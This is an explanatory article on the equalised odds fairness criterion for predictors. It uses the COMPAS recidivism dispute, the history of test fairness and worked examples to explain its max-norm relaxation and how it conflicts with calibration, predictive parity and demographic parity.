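# Equalised odds, its max-norm relaxation, and their conflicts with other definitions of fairness

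## Background: error rates, base rates and the COMPAS dispute

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for predictors, which are rules that guess a yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a defendant will commit another crime. A predictor satisfies equalised odds when two error rates are each the same in every protected group (a group defined by race, sex or a similar attribute): the rate among people whose outcome turns out positive and the rate among people whose outcome turns out negative.

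The name "equalised odds" dates from 2016. That year, journalists, a software company and a team of criminologists disagreed over whether a risk score used in American courts was biased against Black defendants. They worked from the same data and their figures were largely compatible, so the dispute is useful for learning the terms.

### The confusion matrix

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a product of the company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests in the two years after each score. Sorting 7,214 of these people by predicted and actual outcome gives a table called a confusion matrix. The counts come from ProPublica's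 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with totals added.

| | Predicted low risk (Ŷ = 0) | Predicted higher risk (Ŷ = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested (Y = 0) | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| Rearrested (Y = 1) | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

"Positive" carries no praise. The positive outcome here is a new arrest, and a positive prediction is a warning of one. (Arrest is also only a stand-in for crime: some offenders escape arrest, and police arrest some people who did nothing.)

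The base rate is the share of people whose outcome is positive, which here means a new arrest. It is 3,251 out of 7,214, or 45 per cent. The score flagged 2,035 of those 3,251 people, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 63 per cent. The false negative rate (FNR) is the other 37 per cent, who had a low score but were arrested again. The score also flagged 1,282 of the 3,963 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 32 per cent.

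Each of these error rates divides by a row total in the table, the number of people who had a given outcome. The positive predictive value (PPV) divides by a column total, the number of people flagged as higher risk. Of the 3,317 people flagged, 2,035 had a new arrest, so the PPV is 61 per cent. The other 1,282 were false alarms, which count in both calculations. They make up 32 per cent of the people who had no new arrest and 39 per cent of the people flagged. The COMPAS dispute is almost entirely about which of these totals to use.

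### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A confusion matrix requires yes-or-no predictions, so somebody has to choose a threshold. ProPublica counted every score above 4 as a positive prediction, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners noted that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

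Changing the threshold changes the confusion matrix. Raising it flags fewer people, so the FPR and TPR each fall or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases by plotting the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. A threshold low enough to flag everybody gives the point at the top right, where both rates are 1. As the threshold rises, the point moves down and to the left until nobody is flagged and both rates are 0. If the score is unrelated to the outcome, the curve follows the straight diagonal between those corners. A useful score produces a curve that bows above the diagonal towards the top left corner, where the predictor catches every positive case and raises no false alarms.

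The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Each group has its own curve and AUC. Two groups can have nearly the same curve, but the same threshold can put them at quite different points on it if one group's scores are generally higher.

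### Three families of fairness criteria

Equalised odds is one of several ways to compare groups. Demographic parity requires only that the predictor flag an equal share of each group, regardless of their outcomes. Calibration within groups requires scores to match the rate of positive outcomes in every group, so 70 per cent of the people in each group who are given a score of 0.7 should turn out positive. Predictive parity requires equal PPV, so that positive predictions are correct equally often in each group.

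In the textbook literature, including Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, these criteria fall under three headings. The definitions are short once R stands for the score, Y for the outcome and A for the group, and Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give them in this form:

- **Independence**: R has the same distribution in every group. Demographic parity is the version for yes-or-no predictions.
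- **Separation**: among people with the same outcome Y, R has the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no predictions this is equalised odds.
- **Sufficiency**: among people with the same score R, the share with a positive outcome is the same in every group. Calibration within groups adds that this share must equal the score.

Predictive parity is a weakened form of sufficiency because it applies only to people predicted positive. Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why a score can have predictive parity without calibration, or the reverse, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but among people above the threshold, one group's scores are mostly just above it while the other's are mostly near the top of the scale. The flagged members of the second group will then reoffend more often,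 so the PPVs will differ even though the score is calibrated.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Risk scores were already in wide use when ProPublica examined COMPAS. In Broward County they informed decisions about bond, the money a defendant puts up to be released before trial, and in nine states judges saw the results of such assessments at sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016) reported that the COMPAS formula wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. Splitting the confusion matrix by race shows how these differences arise. The percentages are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

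| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, predicted low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, predicted higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, predicted low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, predicted higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
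| Share predicted higher risk | 59% | 35% |

Measured by equalised odds this is a clear failure, in both outcome classes. A Black defendant who would stay clear of arrest for two years had a 45 per cent chance of a higher-risk label, and a white defendant of whom the same was true had a 23 per cent chance. (A fault in ProPublica's dataset inflates the overall rate of rearrest, to 45.1 per cent from a corrected 36.2, but according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.)

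Northpointe, now called Equivant, defended COMPAS by citing its positive predictive value (PPV). In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, and the title of its analysis claims to demonstrate predictive parity, among other things. ProPublica's own figures support the company on predictive parity. Of the defendants labelled higher-risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, a gap that sampling error alone could just about produce. Chouldechova checked every possible threshold and found that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher.

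The criminologists took a third route. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016, asked whether the same score went with the same chance of rearrest in both races. Across the three risk bands it roughly did:

| COMPAS band | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
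| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Flores and colleagues supported this with regressions on 5,278 Black and white defendants. Controlling only for age and sex, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adding the COMPAS score reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significantly different from 1. They concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of recidivism for either race. Chouldechova counts this as calibration, though in a looser sense than calibration within groups. A COMPAS score of 7 is a rank on a ten-point scale, not a 70 per cent probability of reoffending, so one can check only whether defendants who score 7 reoffend at the same rate in each group. The match is also imperfect, since Black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants in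 every score band, and by six percentage points in the lowest.

Two of Flores and colleagues' other complaints bear on the error rates. The first was that Northpointe built the recidivism scales for people already on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. That is a fair point about the tool's intended use, but Broward County did give these scales to pretrial defendants, as Flores and colleagues acknowledged, so the errors occurred in real cases.

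They also complained that ProPublica had turned a tool meant to report three levels of risk into a yes-or-no prediction, and had wrongly counted medium scores as positive. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates dropped to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. This narrowed the gap from about 21 percentage points to 11, but increased the ratio from roughly two to one to three to one. Chouldechova likewise found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs, so changing the threshold alters the size of the disparity but does not remove it.

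The score ranked defendants about equally well within each race. In the criminologists' analysis, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. At ProPublica's threshold, however, Black defendants had an FPR of 0.45 and a TPR of 0.72, while white defendants had an FPR of 0.23 and a TPR of 0.52. Black defendants' scores were generally higher, so the same threshold fell much further up their ROC curve.

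Neither side had the numbers wrong on the central question. ProPublica divided the false alarms, 805 Black defendants and 349 white, by everyone in each group who had no new arrest, and got 45 and 23 per cent. Dividing them instead by everyone in each group whom the score flagged, as predictive parity does, gives 37 and 41 per cent. The tool looks far harsher on Black defendants by the first measure and very slightly harsher on white defendants by the second.

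ProPublica had also run a regression that predicted the COMPAS score from race, criminal record, age, sex and whether the person later reoffended, and found Black defendants 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score. In the manuscript of their reply, Flores and colleagues said they were unsure of the logic of this, since the score comes before the reoffending, and suspected that the journalists had confused their dependent and independent variables. The objection is sound for forecasting, but separation requires comparing the scores of people with the same later outcome, as the regression did, while sufficiency requires comparing the outcomes of people with the same score.

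Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between two groups, as they did here (51 and 39 per cent), no imperfect predictor can have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups.

### Fair tests, 1966 to 1976

Little of this was new. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, American psychologists spent a decade trying to define what made an admissions or hiring test fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) reconstruct this history in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed that a test is biased against a group if a single formula, applied to everyone to predict later performance from test scores, consistently underestimates how the group's members perform. The regressions that the criminologists ran on COMPAS fifty years later are recognisably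 tests of this kind.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that groups of unequal average performance could pass Cleary's check and still fare very differently in selection. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be equal across groups. (COMPAS would fail that as well: it flagged 1.14 Black defendants for every one rearrested, and 0.88 white defendants.)

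In the same year Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into one notation and showed that they conflict. Let ρ_AY be the correlation between group and performance, and ρ_RY the correlation between test score and performance. Each definition fixes the correlation between score and group. Cleary's sets it at ρ_AY / ρ_RY, Thorndike's at ρ_AY, and a third, which requires that group make no difference to the score once performance is held fixed, at ρ_AY × ρ_RY. With ρ_AY at 0.2 and ρ_RY at 0.5, those come to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A fourth definition, the forerunner of demographic parity, sets the correlation at zero. The first three agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are uncorrelated. Otherwise, as the test becomes less accurate, the correlation allowed by Cleary's definition rises and the one allowed by the third falls, so the gap between them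 widens.

The modern criteria followed within five years. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined a fair test as one with equal TPRs, and Robert Linn described equal PPVs without recommending them. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick formulated what is now called equalised odds but rejected it, partly because they mistakenly believed it could hold only where base rates were equal. After that the work largely stopped. In 2001 Cole called its results "ultimately disappointing" because the field had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test was fair.

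## What equalised odds requires and what it leaves open

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the usual definition of equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A predictor satisfies equalised odds if its prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A are independent conditional on the outcome Y. Someone who already knows a person's outcome would then learn nothing more about the prediction from knowing the person's group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses this definition.

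### The definition for predictions and for scores

When outcomes and predictions are both yes-or-no, the definition comes down to two equations, which must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

- Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)
- Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first equation sets the TPRs equal and the second sets the FPRs equal. The overall share of positive predictions may still differ between groups, but only because the share of positive outcomes differs. If a larger share of one group repays their loans, a lender may approve a larger share of that group, provided it approves the same share of each group's repayers and the same share of each group's defaulters.

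On an ROC plot, each group's FPR and TPR define a single point, and equalised odds requires the groups' points to coincide. At ProPublica's threshold, COMPAS's FPR and TPR each differed by about 20 percentage points between Black and white defendants.

Equalised odds does not require a predictor to be accurate. If the predictor flags everybody, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 1 in every group, so equalised odds holds. It also holds if the predictor flags nobody, or flags people by coin toss. Hardt and colleagues therefore use equalised odds as a constraint, and look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

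For a score, equalised odds is the separation criterion. Applying any single threshold to a score that meets it gives a predictor that also satisfies equalised odds. On a ROC plot, the groups must be at the same point at every threshold. This is stricter than having the same ROC curve, since two groups can share a curve but reach each point on it at different thresholds. Hardt and colleagues call curves "matching" if they meet the looser condition and "identical" if they meet the stricter one. The two COMPAS curves enclosed almost equal areas but were far from identical in this sense.

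### Equal opportunity and other relatives

Often one kind of error matters much more than the other. Hardt and colleagues define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, for cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. It requires only the first equation. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the approval rate among people who would default can differ between groups. A lender that approves 80 per cent of repayers in both groups satisfies equal opportunity even if it approves 10 per cent of defaulters in one group and 40 per cent in the other.

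Which equation to keep depends on how the outcome is coded. In COMPAS the positive outcome is a new arrest, so the people with a claim to favourable treatment are those with Y = 0, and the error that harms them is a false positive. The counterpart of equal opportunity is then equal FPRs, also called predictive equality. Barocas and colleagues note that this reversal often causes confusion.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) independently arrived at much the same idea in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* and called its violation "disparate mistreatment". They suggest that pretrial risk assessment might need only equal FPRs, because jailing an innocent person is arguably worse than releasing a guilty one. They also suggest that lending might need only equal FNRs, so that deserving applicants in one group are not refused more often than those in another.

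Their term, "no disparate mistreatment", is broader than equalised odds, however. It covers five error rates, including the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. This rate is one minus the PPV, so equalising it means predictive parity, the standard by which Northpointe defended COMPAS. The term could therefore describe either side's standard in that dispute, and it is equivalent to equalised odds only when it refers to the FPR and FNR together.

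A toy example from the same paper shows that a classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still treat similar people differently. Three men and three women walk past a police officer, and two of each sex carry an illegal weapon. The classifier stops one armed man, one armed woman and both of the unarmed people. For each sex the FNR is 50 per cent and the FPR is 100 per cent, so equalised odds holds. But one man and one woman have identical features apart from sex, with a suspicious bulge in their clothing and no crime scene nearby. The classifier stops the woman, who is unarmed, but not the man, who is armed. Zafar and colleagues classify this as disparate treatment, meaning different decisions for people who differ only in the protected attribute.

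Other names for equalised odds in the literature include error rate balance, which is Chouldechova's term, error-rate parity and conditional procedure accuracy.

### More groups and more outcomes

The definition extends easily to more than two groups, because the two equations only have to hold for every pair of groups. One can also combine race and sex into a single attribute with a value for each combination, but Barocas and colleagues caution that this formal step does not address the distinctive disadvantages of people who belong to several protected groups.

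With more than two outcome classes, two groups can have equal rates of correct classification but differ in how dangerous their errors are. Suppose a hospital's predictor sorts patients into those who should go home, those who need a ward and those who need intensive care. In each of two groups, it correctly identifies 80 per cent of the patients who need intensive care. It assigns the remaining 20 per cent to a ward in the first group but sends them home in the second, which is far more dangerous.

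*Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) rules this out by requiring Pr(Ŷ = z | Y = y) to be the same in every group for every true class y and every predicted class z. Each group must therefore have the same confusion matrix when each row is written as shares of the people in that true class. The shares in a row add up to 1, so with K classes there are K(K − 1) separate rates to equalise, which is two rates for two classes, six for three and 90 for ten.

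*Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) offers two less demanding versions. Multiclass equal opportunity requires only that each class have the same rate of correct classification in every group, so the hospital's predictor could pass. A "classwise" version also requires the overall rate of wrongly assigning people to each class to match across groups. Recent work favours the strict version. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) objects to the equal-opportunity version because it can hide very different patterns of error. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) objects to comparing overall misclassification rates for a similar reason, and proves that equalising every individual type of error is equivalent to full equalised odds.

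The one-line definition also covers continuous quantities, such as a predicted income or the ethnic composition of a district. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that a deterministic predictor, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. If the predictions include some randomness, an informative predictor that satisfies equalised odds exists under mild assumptions.

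### The case against demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as a replacement for demographic parity, which they considered seriously flawed, partly because a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and approving the same percentage of the other at random. Barocas and colleagues add that the group selected at random will then perform worse and acquire a bad track record that the selection created. Equalised odds prevents this, because random approval gives repayers and defaulters the same chance of a loan, while careful selection gives repayers a better chance.

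The second flaw is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If 50 per cent of applicants in one group and 20 per cent in another will repay, a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those applicants and violates demographic parity. The lender satisfies equalised odds, since the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0 in both groups. Hardt and colleagues argue that perfect predictions "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because they match what happens.

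Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, reply that perfect foresight is the wrong benchmark because outcomes depend partly on chance. A predictor can at best capture each person's probability of a positive outcome, which they call the signal. A predictor that captures the signal exactly will usually violate equalised odds.

A lender's best policy can violate equalised odds even when the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose that chance is either 80 or 20 per cent, and that wrongly approving an applicant costs as much as wrongly rejecting one. The best policy is then to approve only the 80 per cent applicants. In a group where half the applicants are of that kind, the policy approves 80 per cent of those who would repay (the TPR) and 20 per cent of those who would not (the FPR). In a group where a quarter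 are, the TPR is 57 per cent and the FPR 8 per cent.

Baer and colleagues would instead compare people who have the same signal and require that their predictions not depend on group. The lender in this example passes that test. They acknowledge the difficulty that nobody normally knows the signal, whereas outcomes are on record. Their objection still limits the perfect-predictor argument, because equalised odds can rule out the best prediction available even though it always allows a perfect one. Hardt and colleagues accept this drawback because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the decision maker, who can invest in better prediction.

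### A worked example

Two groups can have equal error rates and still differ greatly in other respects. For example, a lender might have two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, where 50 per cent of the first group would repay and 20 per cent of the second. If the lender's predictor has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, equalised odds holds exactly.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
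| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, approved (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| Would default, approved (20%) | 100 | 160 |
| Total approved | 500 | 320 |
| Share approved | 50% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The approval rates of 50 and 32 per cent violate demographic parity. Predictive parity also fails, because four in five approved applicants from the first group repay but only one in two from the second. Both violations occur even though the predictor makes errors at the same rates in both groups.

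The cause is the number of people to whom each rate applies. Group 2 has 800 would-be defaulters, against 500 in Group 1, so an FPR of 20 per cent lets through 160 of them instead of 100. It also has fewer repayers to outnumber them. If p is a group's base rate, the PPV is

PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

With p = 0.5 this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80, and with p = 0.2 it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.50.

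Overall accuracy is 80 per cent in both groups here because the predictor is right equally often about repayers and defaulters. If the TPR were 0.9 and the FPR stayed the same, equalised odds would still hold, but accuracy would be 85 per cent in Group 1 and 82 per cent in Group 2.

### Oblivious tests and recorded outcomes

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and groups. For two groups with yes-or-no outcomes and predictions, eight numbers describe that distribution, such as the eight counts in the table of COMPAS results by race. Two predictors with the same eight numbers either both satisfy an oblivious criterion or both fail it, whatever information went into them and whatever caused the outcomes. Equalised odds is oblivious, as are demographic parity, predictive parity and calibration.

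This lets people calculate a predictor's error rates without having its formula, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Hardt and colleagues also wanted to avoid subjective judgements about which features a predictor may use. The drawback is that any conclusion about fairness depends on the recorded outcome.

Tang and Zhang state that they assume the recorded data are unbiased. They give the example of a music school that uses a committee to admit violinists. If the committee was prejudiced and its decisions are the recorded outcome, a predictor could reproduce those decisions with equal error rates in every group and so reproduce the prejudice.

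Decisions can also change the outcomes that an auditor later uses to check them. A defendant in jail has little opportunity to commit a new offence, so a correct prediction that they would reoffend if released may be recorded as a false positive. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) addresses this with counterfactual equalised odds, which replaces Y with the outcome that would have followed under a fixed baseline decision, such as release. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a version for university admissions. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the admission rate must be the same for every race, and likewise among applicants who would not. Nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have graduated, so applying this version requires assumptions that ordinary equalised odds does not.

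### Two scenarios with identical statistics

Even when the outcomes are trustworthy, an oblivious test cannot identify the source of a disparity. Hardt and colleagues proved this by constructing two situations that look very different in terms of fairness but produce identical statistics. In both, a lender predicts repayment for two groups of equal size, with group A and outcome Y each coded 1 or −1. About 88 per cent of group 1 repay, compared with about 12 per cent of group −1.

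In Scenario I, group membership affects repayment, and repayment is reflected in a feature X₂, such as financial activity. X₂ equals the outcome Y plus random noise, so among people with the same outcome it has the same distribution in both groups. Another feature, X₁, perhaps the languages an applicant speaks at home, only reveals the applicant's group. A score based on X₂ alone seems fair, and it satisfies equalised odds. But the most accurate score is A + X₂, where A is the applicant's group, so it adds a point for members of group 1 and deducts one for members of group −1. Hardt and colleagues say this seems, in a sense, to be "profiling".

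In Scenario II, group membership affects wealth, X₃, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is X₃. It makes no direct use of group and does not seem discriminatory, yet it violates equalised odds. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is X₃ − A, which subtracts a point from the richer group's scores and adds one to the poorer group's.

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
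|---|---|---|
| Causal order | Group → repayment → financial activity (X₂) | Group → wealth (X₃) → repayment |
| Most accurate score | A + X₂ | X₃ |
| Best score under equalised odds | X₂ | X₃ − A |
| Score that uses group directly | The most accurate one | The one that satisfies equalised odds |

The construction works because A + X₂ in the first scenario has the same distribution within each group as wealth in the second. In both scenarios, a person whose most accurate score is r repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)). The joint distribution of group, outcome and both scores is therefore identical. For example, a threshold of 0 gives the same rates in both scenarios. With the most accurate score, the TPR is 98 per cent and the FPR 50 per cent in one group, compared with 50 and 2 per cent in the other. With the equalised-odds score, the TPR is 84 per cent and the FPR 16 per cent in both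 groups.

An applicant from group 1 whose most accurate score is 1.5 has a 95 per cent chance of repaying, and an applicant from group −1 whose most accurate score is −0.5 has a 27 per cent chance. Under equalised odds both receive a score of 0.5. In Scenario I this treats two people with the same financial activity alike, which seems just. In Scenario II it ignores a real difference in wealth, the only thing that affects whether they repay. The lender could not determine which scenario applies from any test based on scores, outcomes and groups. Data on all three features would not settle it either, because both causal orders remain possible without assumptions about what the features mean.

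Baer and colleagues think that real cases usually resemble Scenario II, because predictions are mostly about the future and so the features tend to cause the outcome rather than result from it. Equalised odds then has strange consequences. Suppose a loan's interest rate affects repayment but is statistically independent of race, while credit ratings affect repayment and do differ by race. Predicting repayment from the interest rate alone will still generally violate equalised odds. Borrowers who repaid despite poor credit ratings are more likely than other repayers to have had a low rate, so among repayers, interest rates differ by race. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) likewise reports that models which fit every group well generally do not satisfy equalised odds.

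*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proposed responding to the two-scenario result by adding explicit causal assumptions. An auditor who has a diagram of what causes what can ask whether group membership affects a decision through wealth, for example, or by some other route. The answer depends on the diagram being right, as *Causal Humility* (2026) emphasises, and in the two scenarios the data cannot show which diagram is right.

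Hardt and colleagues conclude that whether a predictor satisfies equalised odds does not conclusively show whether it is fair. They recommend using the criterion to find and measure possible problems, which people with detailed knowledge of the field must then investigate.

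## The max-norm measure of how far a predictor departs from equalised odds

Error rates are almost never exactly equal across groups, sometimes for arithmetical reasons. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) give the example of an outcome class that contains two people from one group and three from another. The rate at which a predictor flags people can be 0, 1/2 or 1 for the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for the second, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1. Using equalised odds in practice therefore requires a measure of how far a predictor departs from it.

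Woodworth and colleagues proposed measuring the departure from equalised odds between two groups as the larger of the gap in TPR and the gap in FPR. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, use the same idea for any number of groups.

### Definition

Each group s has a point on the ROC plot, γ(s) = (FPR of s, TPR of s). The max-norm of a pair of numbers, written ‖·‖∞, is the larger of their absolute values. The max-norm distance between groups a and b is therefore

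‖γ(a) − γ(b)‖∞ = max( |FPR(a) − FPR(b)|, |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| ).

The max-norm violation is the largest of these distances over all pairs of groups. A predictor satisfies r-relaxed equalised odds if its violation is at most r, where r is a tolerance between 0 and 1. When r = 0, this is equalised odds, and when r = 1, every predictor satisfies the condition. On a ROC plot, a predictor satisfies r-relaxed equalised odds if all the groups' points fit inside a square with sides of length r parallel to the axes.

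There is no need to check every pair. The largest gap in FPR between any two groups is the highest FPR minus the lowest, and the same goes for the TPR, so

violation = max( highest FPR − lowest FPR, highest TPR − lowest TPR ).

In words, the violation is the larger of the FPR range and the TPR range. Using the FNR instead of the TPR gives the same violation, because the FNR is one minus the TPR and so has the same range.

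At ProPublica's threshold, COMPAS had a violation of 0.21, the gap in FPR between Black and white defendants. The maximum violation is 1, which occurs when a predictor flags everyone with a given outcome in one group and no one with that outcome in another. Tang and Zhang produced such a case with simulated data in which group membership predicted the outcome better than the only other feature did. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was 71 per cent accurate on these data and had a violation of 1.0.

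### A four-group example

Suppose a predictor has these error rates in four groups:

| Group | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Range | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The violation is 0.15, so the predictor satisfies r-relaxed equalised odds for any r of 0.15 or more. The FPR range comes from groups A and D, and the TPR range from groups C and D.

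Averaging the two ranges gives 0.135, which is harder to interpret. It combines the worst FPR gap with the worst TPR gap, which belong to different pairs of groups, so it is larger than the average of the two gaps for any single pair. The highest such average is 0.125, for C and D.

### What the violation does and does not show

A violation of 0.15 guarantees that no two groups, however small, differ by more than 15 percentage points in either error rate. An average would not guarantee this.

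The violation does not show which groups are furthest apart, or in which error rate. It can also stay the same when a predictor changes a great deal. If the TPR in group C rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the TPR range would shrink from 0.12 to 0.04, but the violation would still be 0.15 because of the false positives in group D. A lower violation also does not mean that anybody is better off. Raising the FPR to 0.25 in groups A, B and C would cut the violation to 0.12 by adding false positives in those groups, without removing any in group D.

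The measure does not depend on group size. The violation is 0.15 whether group D has 1,000 people with a negative outcome or only 20. In the first case, the predictor raises 150 more false alarms among them than it would at group A's rate, and in the second, three more.

Woodworth and colleagues had a good reason to compare rates within each group and outcome class rather than shares of the whole population, such as the share who belong to a given group, have a positive outcome and are flagged. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the people with a positive outcome in one group make up 0.5 per cent of the population. With population shares, the predictor could miss every one of them and change the relevant share by only 0.005, well within the tolerance. Dividing by the number of people in each group and outcome class prevents this. However, the rates of small groups rest on few people, so chance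 alone can produce a large violation.

The measure also treats a gap in false positive rates the same as an equal gap in false negative rates, although one kind of error may be much more harmful. Cruz and Hardt look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those within the tolerance. The loss can weight the two errors differently, but the tolerance is the same for both. Someone who thinks one error is worse than the other would have to set separate limits on the gaps in FPR and TPR.

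Adding a group either raises the violation or leaves it unchanged, because an extra value cannot narrow a range. Merging groups cannot raise the violation, because the merged group's rates lie between those of its parts. If groups A, B and C have equal numbers of people in each outcome class, merging them gives an FPR of 0.12 and a TPR of 0.76. The violation then falls from 0.15 to 0.13, although no predictions have changed.

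Violations calculated with different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable. One of Cruz and Hardt's tasks is ACSIncome, which involves predicting income from American census survey data. Their most accurate model, with no fairness constraint, had a violation of 0.38 across four racial groups. When they repeated the experiment with only the two largest groups, White and Black, the corresponding figure was 0.16. (They trained new models for the repeat, so the number of groups may not explain the whole difference.)

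### Other distances, sums and averages

The max-norm is one of several ways to measure the distance between two points. The software that accompanies Cruz and Hardt's paper, described in socialfoundations' *Constraints*, lets the user pick a different norm. The 1-norm is the sum of the two gaps, and the 2-norm is the ordinary straight-line distance. The choice of norm can change which pair of groups is furthest apart. In the example, that pair is A and D under the max-norm, at a distance of 0.15. Under the other two norms it is C and D, which differ substantially in both error rates. Their distance is 0.25 under the 1-norm and 0.18 under the 2-norm.

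In their classification experiments, Tang and Zhang add up the gaps between pairs of groups separately for each outcome and take the larger total. If each of the six pairs in the example is counted once, the FPR gaps add up to 0.47 and the TPR gaps to 0.38, so the result is 0.47. With two groups, this is the same as the max-norm violation. With more, it also depends on the groups whose rates lie between the highest and lowest. If the FPR in group B rose from 0.14 to 0.20, the total would rise to 0.53, but the max-norm violation would not change. The total also grows with the number of groups. Adding a fifth group with the same error rates as group D would raise it from 0.47 to 0.86, even though the groups would be no further apart.

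*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) measures the largest gap between any group's FPR or TPR and the overall rate for people with the same outcome. The overall rate is a weighted average, so this measure depends on the sizes of the groups. If all four groups have equal numbers in each outcome class, the overall FPR is 0.1525 and the overall TPR is 0.775. The largest deviation is then 0.0975, for the FPR of group D. If group D instead made up 70 per cent of each class, with the rest split equally, the overall FPR would be 0.211 and the largest deviation would be 0.111, for group A, even though group A's error rates had not changed.

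A large group pulls the overall rate towards its own, so this measure tends to show small groups as further from the overall rate. Adding a group can also lower the measure. With five groups of equal size, the fifth identical to group D, it drops from 0.098 to 0.084.

This measure and the max-norm violation differ by at most a factor of two. The overall rate always lies between the highest and lowest group rates, so the largest deviation from it is at least half the range of group rates and at most the full range. A limit of 0.05 on deviations from the overall rate therefore permits gaps of up to 0.10 between two groups.

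Having proved that finding the best non-discriminatory yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, Woodworth and colleagues also proposed a looser criterion for training. It replaces full conditional independence with a condition on second moments (variances and covariances), which makes it tractable to find a nearly optimal linear predictor for suitable loss functions.

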